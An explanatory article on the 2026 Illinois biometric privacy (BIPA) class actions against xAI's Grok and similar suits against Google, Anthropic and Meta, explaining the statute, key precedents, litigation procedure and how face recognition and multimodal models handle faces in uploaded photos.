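# The Illinois class action over Grok and biometric privacy

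## The lawsuit in brief and the Illinois law it rests on

In November 2026 Scott Wilson, an Illinois resident, sued xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok. Users can upload a selfie and ask Grok to analyze or edit it. Wilson alleges that in doing so Grok captures a scan of the user's facial geometry, in breach of the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 (BIPA), which requires written consent first. He filed the case as a proposed class action, a suit on behalf of a group that no court has yet approved as a class. In early December 2026 the case was still at its first stage, with no known ruling, and its claims were unproven. Another Illinois resident, Cesar Padilla, had filed a similar suit in October over selfies he had asked Grok to turn into images such as a professional headshot, as MediaPost reported in *Grok Sued Over Biometric Privacy* (2026).

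### Which company is the defendant

xAI began as a separate Elon Musk venture and in March 2025 bought X Holdings, the owner of the social network X. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, then acquired xAI's parent, X.AI Holdings Corp., effective February 2, 2026. Both dates come from SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing for its planned stock market listing. In July 2026 the company announced on X that it was now SpaceXAI (Moon, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, 2026). On October 4 Musk posted that he would rename it again, to SpaceXSI, following President Trump's push to replace the phrase "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (Reuters, *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI*, 2026).

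The company named in the user contract also changed. In April, xAI's *Terms of Service* (2026) named X.AI LLC, a Nevada company, as the other party. The October 27 version, SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), names SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC, also a Nevada company, with its main office in Austin, Texas. These are very probably the same company under different names.

The renaming should matter little to the lawsuit, because a company that changes its name keeps its debts and legal liabilities. American law treats a parent and its subsidiary as separate companies, so SpaceX is not liable for what xAI did merely because it owns xAI. To hold SpaceX liable, a plaintiff would have to show that SpaceX itself took part in collecting the data, or persuade a court to disregard the separation between the two companies, which courts do reluctantly. Reporters still often use the old name, as in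 KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*, about a different case over Grok.

### Why Illinois passed the Act

The push for BIPA came from the bankruptcy of Pay By Touch, a San Francisco company that let shoppers pay by pressing a finger on a reader linked to their bank account. The company had run pilots in Illinois stores. It entered bankruptcy in late 2007 and shut the service down in March 2008. When Kathleen Ryg presented the bill in the Illinois House that May, she told her colleagues that thousands of customers of chains such as Jewel-Osco and Shell did not know what would become of their biometric and financial data. She added that a bankruptcy court had recently approved a sale of the database. A fingerprint database is an asset that creditors in a bankruptcy want sold, and Illinois had little law to protect the people whose fingerprints it contained.

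The legislature explained its reasoning in section 5 of the Act. People can replace a leaked Social Security number but not a fingerprint or a face, so the legislature found that someone whose biometrics leak "has no recourse".

Lawmakers in 2008 were mostly thinking about payments and security checks. The law's findings mention finger scans at grocery stores, gas stations and school cafeterias, and lawmakers almost certainly did not have in mind a chatbot that retouches photos. I don't think much follows from that alone, since courts routinely apply old statutes to technology that the drafters never saw.

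The legislature also found that the full ramifications of biometric technology "are not fully known", which fits a broad reading of the Act. But xAI could still argue from the history that the Act targets systems that tell people apart, and that a photo editor does not do this.

### What the Act protects

BIPA is chapter 740, act 14 of the Illinois Compiled Statutes. Section 10, which contains its definitions, limits the central term, "biometric identifier", to retina and iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of hand or face geometry. A person's way of walking is not on the list, though it may be just as distinctive. The section also explicitly excludes signatures, photographs, tattoo descriptions, and physical descriptions such as height or eye color, among other things.

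The Act also protects "biometric information", which is information based on a biometric identifier and used to identify an individual, however a company captures, converts, stores or shares it. Without this provision, a company could turn a fingerprint into a string of numbers, delete the fingerprint, and argue that it no longer held anything the Act protects. The definition excludes information derived from items that the Act does not count as biometric identifiers, such as photographs.

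A selfie is a photograph, so xAI can store the picture itself without breaching BIPA. Wilson's case depends on whether Grok produces a scan of the face when it processes the picture. BIPA does not define "scan" or "face geometry", and much of the legal fight will probably be over those terms.

The duties apply to any "private entity", which includes individuals, companies and associations but not state or local government. xAI qualifies under any of its names.

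### The five duties

Section 15 contains the rules that Wilson accuses xAI of breaking. The selfie examples here assume that Grok computes a face template, a set of numbers that software can use to match images of the same person, and that the template counts as a biometric identifier. Both assumptions are open to dispute.

Section 15(a) requires a company in possession of biometric data to write, publish and follow a retention policy. The policy must provide for permanent destruction of the data once the company has achieved its original purpose for collecting the data, or within three years of the person's last interaction with the company, whichever comes first. If Grok made a template to produce a headshot, xAI would have to delete the template once the headshot was done, even if three years had not passed.

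Section 15(b) governs consent and is at the center of most BIPA suits. Before a company collects or captures someone's biometric data, it must tell that person in writing that it is doing so, for what specific purpose, and how long it will keep and use the data. It must also receive a written release, which means informed written consent. Since August 2024, an electronic signature has been enough. For a selfie, xAI would have to tell the user that it was going to measure their face, why, and how long it would keep the measurements, then get the user's agreement before Grok processed the photo. The release must come from the person whose face it is or that person's legal representative, so it is not clear that a user who uploads a group photo can sign for everyone in it.

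How hard it is to comply depends on the product. *Lawsuits accuse Chicago delivery robot companies*, a *Chicago Sun-Times* article by Oberoi, describes two suits from October 2026 over food delivery robots. The plaintiffs allege that the robots scan the faces and hands of customers and of people they pass on the sidewalk. Both companies deny collecting biometric data this way. A robot has no practical way to get a signature from a passer-by, but a chatbot can show a notice before it accepts a photo, so complying would be fairly easy for xAI, at least for pictures that users upload of themselves.

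Section 15(c) bars a company from selling, leasing, trading or otherwise profiting from biometric data. It has no exception for consent, so xAI could not sell a selfie's face template to an advertiser even if the user had agreed. "Otherwise profit" is harder to interpret, because almost any commercial product that uses a face makes money from it in some loose sense. In *Vance v. Microsoft* (2021), a federal court read the words more narrowly, as covering deals in which a company gives someone access to the data and gets something of value in return. Plaintiffs continue to test how broadly the section applies. In a suit over Lensa, an app that turns selfies into avatars, they alleged that its maker, Prisma Labs, had extracted facial geometry from users' selfies and trained its model on it, breaching sections 15(a), (b) and (c), according to Knowing Machines' *Flora v. Prisma Labs*.

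Section 15(d) allows a company to disclose biometric data only if the person consents, the disclosure completes a financial transaction the person requested, or a law, warrant or subpoena requires it. xAI could not, for example, give an outside contractor the template made from a selfie merely because doing so would be useful.

Last, section 15(e) requires a company to protect biometric data with the reasonable care usual in its industry, and at least as well as it protects its other confidential and sensitive information, such as account numbers and passcodes. If xAI encrypted users' passwords but not the templates from their selfies, it would have a problem under this section even without a data breach.

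Section 15(b) applies to a company that collects, captures or otherwise obtains biometric data, while the other four duties apply to a company "in possession" of it. This difference could matter for an AI model. If Grok measures a face, uses the measurements for a second and discards them, a court might find that xAI captured the data but doubt that it possessed the data in a meaningful sense. The consent claim would then survive, but the other claims might not.

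### Who can sue, and for how long

Section 20 of BIPA lets "any person aggrieved" by a violation sue, and a winning plaintiff can recover fixed sums without proving a financial loss. The law gives no state agency the job of enforcing it. Texas also has a biometric privacy law, but only its attorney general can bring a case. The right of individuals to sue is a large part of why Illinois has so many of these suits. Cities 92.9, an Illinois radio station, put the number at thousands since 2015, most against employers who scanned workers' fingerprints, faces or voices.

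It was unclear for a decade who counted as "aggrieved", until the Illinois Supreme Court decided the question in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* in January 2019. In 2014, a Six Flags amusement park had taken the thumbprint of Stacy Rosenbach's fourteen-year-old son for a season pass when he visited on a school trip. She alleged that neither of them had received the written notice BIPA requires or signed a release. She did not allege that anyone had stolen or misused the print. Six Flags argued that she could not sue over a breach of the notice and release rules without some further injury, and an appeals court agreed.

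The Illinois Supreme Court unanimously reversed. It held that a person is "aggrieved," in the word's long-settled legal meaning, when someone infringes their legal right, and noted that Illinois lawmakers write a requirement of actual damage into a statute when they want one. The justices also reasoned that making people wait until they were harmed to sue would defeat the Act's purpose, because the Act relies on private suits for enforcement and is meant to prevent irreversible harm.

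Wilson has to show that xAI captured a face scan, but because of *Rosenbach* he does not have to show that the scan leaked or that anyone misused it. Federal courts apply a separate test of injury under the US Constitution, which *Rosenbach* does not control.

BIPA sets no deadline for suing. In *Tims v. Black Horse Carriers*, a case about a time clock that read workers' fingerprints, the employer argued for the one-year limit that Illinois applies to libel and to privacy claims involving publication. The appeals court applied that limit to claims under sections 15(c) and (d) and a five-year limit to the others. In February 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court applied the state's default five-year limit to all BIPA claims, partly because two deadlines within one statute would be confusing.

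Five years before November 2026 was November 2021, when xAI did not yet exist, so no Grok user's claim was too old under the statute when Wilson filed. But companies sometimes try to set a shorter deadline by contract.

### From complaint to trial or settlement

A class action starts with a complaint by one or a few named plaintiffs. Katelin Cruz's *Class Action Complaint* of December 2025, a BIPA suit against the AI company Fireflies.AI, is typical. She sues for herself and "all other persons similarly situated, known and unknown", and she separates the allegations she knows from her own experience from the rest. Most plaintiffs in these cases have to do that, because someone like Wilson can know that he uploaded a selfie but cannot observe what the model computed from it.

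In federal court, the defendant then has 21 days after receiving the complaint to respond, or 60 days after the plaintiff's request if it agrees to skip formal delivery. Judges often allow more time, so a month or two without a response would be normal. The parties may also first dispute where the case should be heard. In the California case that KQED covered, where four people allege that Grok made sexualized images of them, xAI asked the judge to move the suit to Texas. The current Grok terms also name Texas courts as the venue for disputes and include a class action waiver. Wilson's and Padilla's suits overlap, and judges commonly combine such cases or put one on hold.

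The defendant usually files a motion to dismiss next, asking the judge to end the case early because the complaint states no valid claim even if its facts are true. The judge hears no evidence at this point, so careful drafting of the complaint matters a lot. In *Martell v. X Corp.* (2024), a federal judge in Illinois dismissed a BIPA suit over software that X used to screen images for nudity. The plaintiff had not alleged that the software's output identified the people pictured, as Inside Privacy's *Illinois Federal Court Dismisses BIPA Suit Against X* explains.

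If the complaint survives, the case moves into discovery, where each side can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. This may be the most important stage in a case about how an AI model works, because xAI's engineers would have to explain what Grok does with a face.

The plaintiff must also ask the judge to certify the class, and until the judge does, he represents only himself. In federal court he must show that the group is too large for ordinary joint suits, that its members share common questions, that his claim is typical of theirs, and that he and his lawyers will represent them adequately. When the class wants money, he must usually also show that the common questions outweigh the individual ones and that a class action is the better way to decide the dispute. BIPA cases tend to meet these requirements because a company's software generally treats every user's photo alike.

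A suit over Apple's Photos app shows how long such cases can take. Cities 92.9 reported that the plaintiffs filed it in an Illinois state court in 2020, accusing Apple of making face templates from users' pictures without consent, and that Apple quickly moved it to federal court. Judge Nancy Rosenstengel let the claims proceed in 2022. She certified the class on June 5, 2026, reasoning that the question of whether Apple can identify users from their faceprints has the same answer for everyone. The plaintiffs estimate that the class could include 6.5 million people. By then both sides had asked for summary judgment, a ruling without trial when the important facts are undisputed, but she had not yet decided.

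Certification raises a defendant's potential liability so much that many defendants settle soon after it, or earlier to avoid it. A class settlement needs the judge's approval, and members of a class seeking money normally get notice and a chance to opt out. Trials are rare. The first BIPA class action to reach a jury verdict was *Rogers v. BNSF Railway*, a case about truck drivers' fingerprints, in October 2022, fourteen years after the Act took effect.

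## The complaints against Grok and other AI chatbots

Wilson's central allegation is that Grok scans users' faces. Much else about his complaint remains unconfirmed, including the court, the case number, the exact filing date, his lawyers and the companies he named as defendants. It is also unclear what he uploaded, what he asked Grok to do with it, how he says the scanning works, which parts of section 15 he invokes, how he defines the class and what relief he wants. There is no known reply from xAI.

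The most important missing detail is how the plaintiff describes the capture of biometric data. A complaint that says only that Grok "scans" faces would be at real risk of dismissal, as the *Martell* plaintiff found. A complaint that explained which features Grok locates and what it measures would be harder to dismiss. The court also matters, because a federal judge would apply the separate constitutional test of injury. The date of the plaintiff's upload would determine which version of Grok's terms applied, since the company issued a new version on October 27.

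Wilson's allegation covers analysis as well as editing. Grok replies in text when someone asks whether a haircut suits them, and creates a new picture when someone asks for a headshot. The two requests may use different parts of the software, so a judge could find that Grok scans faces for one and not the other. That would complicate class certification. A class limited to people who asked for edited images would be smaller but easier to defend.

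### Padilla's suit and the number of Grok cases

In his suit, Padilla alleges that Grok automatically "captured biometrics" from his selfies, and that xAI collected and kept faceprints, or face templates, without first getting users' written consent, MediaPost reported on October 12. The allegation that xAI kept the faceprints matters because most of the Act's duties depend on possession. Proof that xAI kept them would probably have to come from discovery.

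The Law360 article *SpaceXAI's Grok Sued For Breaking Ill. Law With Face Scans* describes a proposed class action in Illinois federal court over face photos that users upload to generate edited images. This is probably Padilla's suit, although the plaintiff's name isn't in the summary.

There are at least two BIPA suits over Grok, and there may be more, since the headline of a Reuters analysis published on October 13, before Wilson sued, referred to "Grok cases". Any others are probably recent as well. *Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act Litigation v. AI companies* (2026), from the AI litigation blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, listed twelve BIPA suits against AI companies in late May, none of which involved Grok. The list covers only federal courts and may be incomplete even for those, since Katelin Cruz's suit against Fireflies.AI does not appear under her name.

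No known order joins the Grok suits. If both are in the federal court for northern Illinois, either side can ask to have the later case reassigned to the judge who has the earlier one, and that judge can then combine them. The plaintiffs would usually then file a single new complaint, so Wilson's might never get a ruling. The judge would also choose which lawyers represent the proposed class. Padilla's lawyers might have a slight advantage because he sued first, but judges care more about experience and the work each team has done. If Wilson sued in state court, a federal judge could not combine the cases unless xAI first moved his to federal court.

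Padilla's case will probably be the first to show how xAI intends to defend itself. If his lawyers asked xAI in mid-October to waive formal service of the complaint and xAI agreed, its response would be due in mid-December, unless the judge allowed more time.

Other suits over Grok rest on different laws. Two state attorneys general sued Musk's companies on November 23 over sexualized images that Grok made, according to Rankin (2026) in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*. *Skaggs v. X.AI*, a privacy case from May, alleges that tracking code on Grok's website shares users' conversations with Google, Meta and TikTok, according to ClassAction.org (2026) in *Grok Lawsuit Alleges Chatbot Secretly Shares User Conversations With Google, Meta, TikTok*. That claim does not involve biometrics.

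### How similar suits against other companies compare

Three other suits from 2026, against Google, Anthropic and Meta, also concern pictures of faces. They differ mainly in why the company allegedly captured the face data.

| Plaintiff and defendant | Filed | Alleged reason for capturing face data | Closeness to Wilson's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, xAI | November 2026, court unconfirmed | To analyze or edit users' selfies | |
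| Padilla, xAI | October 2026, federal court | To make new images from his selfies | Very close: same product and theory |
| Adams, Google | March 2026, Illinois state court | To edit his photo | Close: same theory, different product |
| Ortiz Colón, Anthropic | November 2026, court unconfirmed | To verify identity | Distant: identification was the purpose |
| Facebook and Instagram users, Meta | September 2026, federal court | To develop and run facial recognition and generative AI | Partial: covers AI training |

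### Google and the edited profile picture

John Adams sued Google in Cook County Circuit Court over its chatbot, Gemini. According to Cities 92.9, he alleges that in late 2025 he uploaded a close-up photo of his face and asked for a professional profile picture to use on sites like LinkedIn. He asked Gemini to put him in a suit and tidy his hair, told it "I am not balding", and then asked for more realistic hair and less darkness under his eyes. Gemini made many edited photos of him.

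Adams says that Google scanned his face to do this without his written consent and failed to tell users properly how it would collect, store, use and destroy the scans. The consent and notice claims fit section 15(b), and the complaint about destruction may also involve the retention policy that section 15(a) requires. He is seeking $1,000 or $5,000 per violation for a class that could include thousands of Illinois residents.

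Google's obvious reply is that Adams chose to upload the photo and got what he asked for. His lawyers contend that Google needed his written consent anyway. Padilla's case raises the same problem, and Wilson's almost certainly does too. Suing over selfies helps plaintiffs because the person who used the chatbot is also the person in the picture. But that person, unlike a stranger in the background of someone else's photo, probably accepted the company's terms.

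The prompts also show why the theory is plausible. Gemini could draw a suit without using Adams's face, but a profile picture is useless if he is no longer recognizable in it. To preserve the likeness, the model has to carry over something distinctive about him from the original photo. It is harder to say whether that something is a "scan of face geometry" or just a picture that the software has copied and changed.

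By late May the case had evidently moved to federal court, because Chat GPT Is Eating the World listed it there under Judge Sunil Harjani, who dismissed *Martell*. In *Illinois Federal Court Rejects Class Action* (2024), Maatman, Donoho and Zmick, lawyers at a firm that defends companies in class actions, Duane Morris, concluded from that ruling that plaintiffs face significant hurdles when a technology neither performs facial recognition nor records distinct facial measurements.

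This is a bad sign for Adams, but it doesn't settle his case. A nudity filter has little need to capture what distinguishes one face from another, whereas Gemini had to produce pictures that still looked like Adams. If Harjani rules on this before any judge rules on Grok, his decision will probably be the best available guide to Wilson's chances, though it would not bind another judge, even one in the same courthouse.

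### Earlier suits over selfie apps and voices

The theory is older than these chatbot cases. The plaintiffs in the Lensa avatar case made a similar claim. In July 2024 another plaintiff sued Wombo Studios, a Canadian developer whose apps include Make Your Selfies Sing and an avatar maker. ClassAction.org reported in *Class Action Lawsuit Claims Wombo AI Apps Collected, Shared Illinois Users' Face Scans Without Consent* (2024) that the plaintiff alleged Wombo captured and stored users' facial scans and shared their biometric information with unrelated third parties. Such sharing would fall under section 15(d), but neither Padilla nor Adams is known to make that claim.

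Plaintiffs have an easier case against avatar apps in one respect, because those apps mainly transform faces. Grok and Gemini accept pictures of almost anything, and xAI could argue that Grok uses the same general method for a face as for a dog or a kitchen. That argument would be weaker if discovery showed that xAI had added a separate component for detecting or preserving faces.

Suits over voices may also be useful guides. Half of the twelve cases on the May list are against companies that work mainly with sound: the music generators Suno and Uncharted Labs, the synthetic speech company ElevenLabs, and Fireflies.AI, which transcribes meetings and faces three of the suits. BIPA also leaves "voiceprint" undefined. If a court held that an AI model creates a voiceprint when it learns to imitate someone's voice, Wilson could argue that a model which reproduces a face has scanned it. Four of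 the twelve suits, some of them over voices, include copyright claims, which will probably raise the question of whether federal copyright law overrides the BIPA claim, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) suits v. AI companies* (2026). That question is unlikely to matter for selfies.

### Anthropic and the identity check

José Enrique Ortiz Colón sued Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, over a photo taken for an identity check. In a typical check of this kind, the user photographs an ID card and takes a selfie, and software computes a face template from each to see whether they match. If Anthropic's check worked this way, the purpose of the photo was to produce a template, and Ortiz Colón avoids the hardest question in Wilson's case because Anthropic cannot argue, as xAI can about a photo editor, that the software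 never tries to work out who anyone is.

He would probably face other difficulties. People often see a consent screen before an identity check, so a lot could depend on what the screen told him and whether he agreed to it. Companies also often hire a specialist firm to do the matching, and if Anthropic did, it could argue that the other firm collected the data. Whether either point applies here is unconfirmed, as are the court and the parts of section 15 that he invokes. A win for him would do little to help Wilson, because it would not show that editing a photo involves a scan.

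### Meta and the use of photos for training

The suit against Meta concerns photos from Facebook and Instagram. The plaintiffs' law firm, Wexler Boley & Elgersma (2026), announced that it had filed the case on September 4 in the federal court for northern Illinois (No. 1:26-cv-10773). The plaintiffs accuse Meta of collecting, storing and using users' facial images and biometric information without their consent to develop and operate facial recognition and generative AI.

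The facial recognition part of this suit is a more conventional BIPA claim than Wilson's, since facial recognition systems are designed to match faces. The generative AI part is closer to his, but it concerns what a company did with photos while building a model, whereas his concerns what happens when someone uses the finished product.

That difference affects what each side can prove. Someone who uploads a selfie to Grok knows which photo it processed and roughly when. A Facebook user can't easily tell whether a particular picture ended up in a training set. Law360's *Meta Looks To Toss Facial Data AI Training Claims* reports that Meta made this point when it asked a judge to dismiss a suit over facial data and AI training.

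Training could still become part of the Grok litigation. Consent under section 15(b) is for a specific purpose, so agreeing to a face scan for a headshot would not count as agreeing to the scan's use in training. The Lensa plaintiffs combined claims about capture and training in one suit. If Wilson or Padilla did the same, xAI would have to explain both what Grok does while editing a selfie and what happens to the selfie after Grok returns the edited picture.

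## What an AI model does with a face in an uploaded photo

Face recognition software computes a template from a face so that it can tell one person from another. A chatbot can edit a selfie without computing a template, but its internal numbers still contain a good deal of information about the face. A company can also build face recognition software into an image editor. It is unknown whether xAI has done so with Grok.

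### How face recognition software works

A typical system starts with a detector that draws a box around each face in the photo. Another program then locates landmarks inside the box, commonly the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. The software uses these points to rotate, scale and crop the picture so that the eyes and mouth always fall in about the same place.

This last step, alignment, seems to affect accuracy a lot. *Adaptive Calibration for Fair and Performant Facial Recognition* (2026) reports results for ArcFace, a widely used face recognition model, on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard test collection of web photos. ArcFace gave the right answer for 81.68% of photo pairs with an older set of templates, and for 98.80% after the researchers recomputed the templates with proper alignment. Other differences between the two sets may explain part of the gap.

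A neural network then turns the aligned face into a template, which for ArcFace is a list of 512 numbers. Engineers train the network on photos labeled by person, adjusting it until photos of the same person produce more similar lists than photos of different people do. A template is a kind of embedding, which is a list of numbers that a neural network uses to represent an input.

The individual numbers in a template usually don't correspond to anything a person could name, such as the distance between the eyes. Landmarks are closer to geometry in the everyday sense, because they are positions on a face. Some software uses landmarks without ever computing a template. For example, a camera filter can put cartoon sunglasses on someone by locating their eyes, without identifying the person.

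Finally, the software compares two templates, usually by cosine similarity. If each list of numbers is an arrow in space, the cosine similarity measures how closely the two arrows point in the same direction:

$$\text{similarity}(a,b) = \frac{a_1b_1 + a_2b_2 + \dots + a_nb_n}{\sqrt{a_1^2 + \dots + a_n^2}\;\sqrt{b_1^2 + \dots + b_n^2}}$$

The result is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The software reports a match if the score reaches a threshold its operator chose.

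Suppose templates had only three numbers and the threshold was 0.4. Anna's stored template is (2, 1, 2), and a new photo of her produces (2, 2, 1). Multiplying the corresponding numbers and adding the results gives 4 + 2 + 2 = 8. Each arrow has a length of 3, because the squares of its numbers add up to 9, so the score is 8 ÷ (3 × 3), or 0.89, and the software reports a match. A stranger's photo produces (2, 1, −2). The sum is 4 + 1 − 4 = 1 and the arrow's length is again 3, so the score is 1 ÷ 9, or 0.11. The software reports no match, even though two of the stranger's three numbers are the same as Anna's.

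Real scores separate people about as clearly. *AI-Powered Facial Mask Removal Is Not Suitable For Identification* (Cooper and Farid, 2026) used ArcFace to compare two photos of each of 100 people, taken in different settings, and got an average score of 0.71. Pairs of different people of the same gender and race averaged 0.04. Judging from the spread of those scores, a threshold of about 0.23 would let through one false match in 100, and one of about 0.42 would let through one in a million. Raising the threshold also makes the software miss more true matches, but with a gap this wide it would miss very few.

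A phone that unlocks when its owner looks at it compares one face with one stored template, which engineers call verification. A police search that compares one face with a large database is called identification. Recognition systems keep templates so that they have something to compare a new face with. Someone who uploads a selfie and asks for a headshot isn't asking for that comparison, so an image editor doesn't have the same reason to keep a template after it returns the picture.

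### How a multimodal model processes a photo

A multimodal model normally has no step that searches for a face. Its software resizes the photo if necessary and cuts it into a grid of small squares called patches. In OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator*, a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels becomes 1,024 patches (32 rows of 32), each 32 pixels wide. Other models use different sizes. The encoders in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) produce 256 patches from a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, which works out to a 16-by-16 grid of patches 14 pixels wide.

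A patch of 14 by 14 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value for each of its 196 pixels, or 588 numbers in all. The model multiplies these by weights it learned in training to produce an embedding for the patch, often about a thousand numbers long, and adds information about the patch's position in the picture. A series of layers then updates every patch's embedding using the others. After a few layers, the embedding for a patch on the left eye also reflects the right eye, the nose and the lighting in the room.

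A component called the vision encoder does all this. In a common design, a further step converts the patch embeddings into the form that the language model uses for words, and the language model processes them together with the user's question. It then writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

If the face in a selfie is 512 pixels tall and 384 wide, and the model divides the image into 32-pixel patches, the face covers 16 × 12 = 192 patches. The model computes an embedding for each patch by the same method it uses for the wallpaper behind the face. If the user moves a little to the left and takes another selfie, nearly all of those embeddings change. A face template, by contrast, is a single list of numbers designed to change as little as possible between photos of the same person.

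This difference helps xAI, but the patch embeddings may still contain information about who the person is. A model can give useful advice about whether bangs would suit someone's face only if the embeddings contain some information about the shape of that face.

### How an editor keeps a likeness

An image editor also begins by encoding the photo, but it must be able to draw a picture from the encoding. In Stable Diffusion, an image generator with openly available code, the encoder compresses a 512-by-512-pixel picture from 786,432 color values to 16,384 numbers. To edit the photo, the software uses a method called diffusion, which adds random noise to these numbers and then removes it over many steps, with the prompt guiding each step. A decoder then turns the result back into pixels.

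An autoregressive editor works more like a chatbot. It converts the photo into a sequence of tokens, then generates a new sequence one token at a time, basing each on the prompt, the original photo and the tokens it has already generated. A decoder turns the new sequence into a picture.

How much information about the face the model needs depends on the request. If a user wants a different background, the software can leave the face's pixels unchanged. A new hairstyle also leaves most of the face as it was. To turn the person to face the other way, the model has to draw parts of the face that the photo doesn't show, and the person still has to be recognizable. Ren, Zhang and Xia (2026), in *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models*, arranged their editing tests from changes that keep most of the visible face to changes of pose and viewpoint. A professional headshot probably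 falls in between, since it changes the clothes and lighting and often the expression.

When the model redraws a face, the numbers it computes have to represent details such as the shape of the nose and the spacing of the eyes, as well as the person's age and hair color. A good headshot is therefore strong evidence that the model processed information specific to the user's face.

A picture from Grok that closely resembles the person in the uploaded photo is only limited evidence that Grok computed a face template. Face recognition software would also match a photocopy with the original, and a photocopier doesn't compute a template. The plaintiffs need to show what happened to the face inside Grok, so they need more evidence than the output picture.

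### Editors that include face recognition

Some published image generators compute a template. InstantID, released in 2024, runs a face detector and a face recognition model on a reference photo, then gives the image generator the resulting face embedding and the positions of the facial landmarks. PuLID, also from 2024, combines a face recognition embedding with features from a general image model. If Grok worked like InstantID, it would carry out every step of face recognition except the final comparison, and the plaintiffs could describe precisely what it captured.

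These systems also show that a template can be used to recreate a face. *Unmasking Face Embeddings* (2026) explains that generators such as InstantID can produce a face directly from a face recognition embedding. Researchers have also trained other networks to reconstruct faces from the embeddings of particular recognition models. The copies are imperfect, but a company that deleted users' selfies and kept their templates could still generate images of their faces.

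Most general-purpose image editors need only a photo and an instruction. Ren and colleagues include OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and Google's Nano Banana 2 in this group and say these models infer a person's identity from the photo with each new request. They contrast this with a product their company, Phota Labs, makes. That product builds a profile of a person once and reuses it for later pictures. They acknowledge that storing a profile raises more privacy concerns than using a photo for one request, and recommend consent, access controls and a way to delete the profile.

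The contrast is useful, but I would not treat it as proof of how the OpenAI and Google products work internally. Neither company publishes those models, so Ren and colleagues can see what a user supplies but not every program that runs afterward. A face recognition step could run in these products, or in Grok, without the user or an outside tester noticing.

A company can also use face recognition while it develops an editor and leave it out of the finished product. PuLID's training used a recognition model to check that generated faces resembled the reference. An engineer can use ArcFace for the same check when comparing two versions of an editor before release. If the plaintiffs found face recognition code at xAI through discovery, they would still have to show that it ran on users' selfies.

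### How well general models recognize faces

If general multimodal models could not distinguish people at all, it would be hard to argue that their embeddings contain anything like a template. Researchers have tested whether these models can distinguish people by asking them questions about faces and by examining their embeddings directly.

*Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition* (Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2025) tested 27 openly available models by giving them two photos at a time and asking whether they showed the same person. Each test collection had 6,000 pairs, half of them true matches, and some models scored no better than the 50% or so expected from guessing. The strongest models came fairly close to specialized software on the easiest collection but fell far behind it on AgeDB-30, where the photos of each person were taken about 30 years apart.

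| Model | LFW | AgeDB-30 | Average of six collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialized face recognition model | 99.83% | 98.28% | 97.31% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, the best multimodal model | 93.28% | 66.03% | 81.10% |
| InternVL3-38B, the largest tested | 90.10% | 55.72% | 72.55% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 50.00% | 50.00% | 50.00% |

Even on LFW, the best multimodal model made about forty times as many errors as the specialized one. Larger models were not reliably better. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL scored 79.32% on LFW, below the 7-billion version's 89.48%.

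A follow-up paper, *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2026), asked models to rate from 0 to 100 how likely two faces were to belong to the same person. It reports each model's equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false matches and missed matches are equally common. Guessing gives 50%. On the IJB-C collection, Qwen2-VL-7B had an equal error rate of 8.54%, and FaceLLM-8B, which its developers had trained further on faces, had 5.13%. On another collection, RFW, the rates were 34.39% and 29.46%.

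Öztürk and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of photos per person. IJB-C has an average of about 20 images or video frames for each side of a comparison, while RFW has fewer than four, so errors average out more on IJB-C. A single selfie uploaded to Grok is closer to RFW, the harder case.

These results probably understate what current commercial models can do. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel left commercial models out because of the licenses on the photo collections. *FaceXBench* (Narayan, VS and Patel, 2025) included two, GPT-4o and Gemini Pro 1.5, in its test of 5,000 multiple-choice questions about faces, and found that even those had a lot of room to improve. Both are now very old by the field's standards, and none of the three studies tested Grok.

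### Identity information inside the embeddings

A chatbot's answer is also an indirect measure of what its embeddings contain, because the language model may not use details that the vision encoder has recorded, and developers often train chatbots not to identify people. The second kind of test avoids both problems by examining the embeddings directly.

*From Measurement to Mitigation* (2026) examines four image encoders, including CLIP and DINOv3, whose developers did not train them to recognize people. When the researchers plotted CLIP's embeddings for 1,600 photos of 80 people, photos of the same person clustered, so the encoder had learned to represent features that distinguish people. CLIP learned from web images and their captions, many of which name the people shown, and this may have helped. The researchers also tested how well simple classifiers trained on the embeddings could verify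 identity while keeping false matches rare.

They then removed much of this information by finding and deleting the directions in the embeddings that varied most with identity (192 in CLIP's case). After that, the same kind of classifier could do little better than guess who was who, but the embeddings remained useful for other tasks. A company that only wanted to answer questions about photos could therefore probably remove much of the identity information. An image editor that has to preserve a likeness could not do this so easily, because it needs the details that the method removes.

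General embeddings may also be fairly easy to turn into something like a template. *Unmasking Face Embeddings* cites earlier research that found that face recognition models and general image models arrange their embeddings in compatible ways. Multiplying one model's embeddings by a fixed table of numbers raised recognition across models from chance to competitive accuracy. If xAI kept embeddings of users' selfies, someone with the right table might be able to match them against a database of faces, even if xAI hadn't designed them for that.

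xAI might prefer the approach of *Position* (2026), a paper which argues that age estimation models do not process biometric data. Its test is whether a model's output can verify faces, and it compares 14 models, among them general-purpose vision models, with ArcFace as the example of real identification ability. xAI could run the same test on Grok, but it would be taking a risk. If Grok's embeddings turned out to verify people well, the plaintiffs could use the result. Whether a court should care about what the numbers could do or only about what xAI does with them is a legal question.

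These experiments can't show that a company stores a template. A researcher who tests an encoder runs it on their own computer and chooses to save the embeddings. A commercial service can compute the same embeddings in a fraction of a second, use them to produce an answer and discard them. The ability to distinguish faces comes from the model's weights, which are the same for every user and exist before anyone uploads a selfie.

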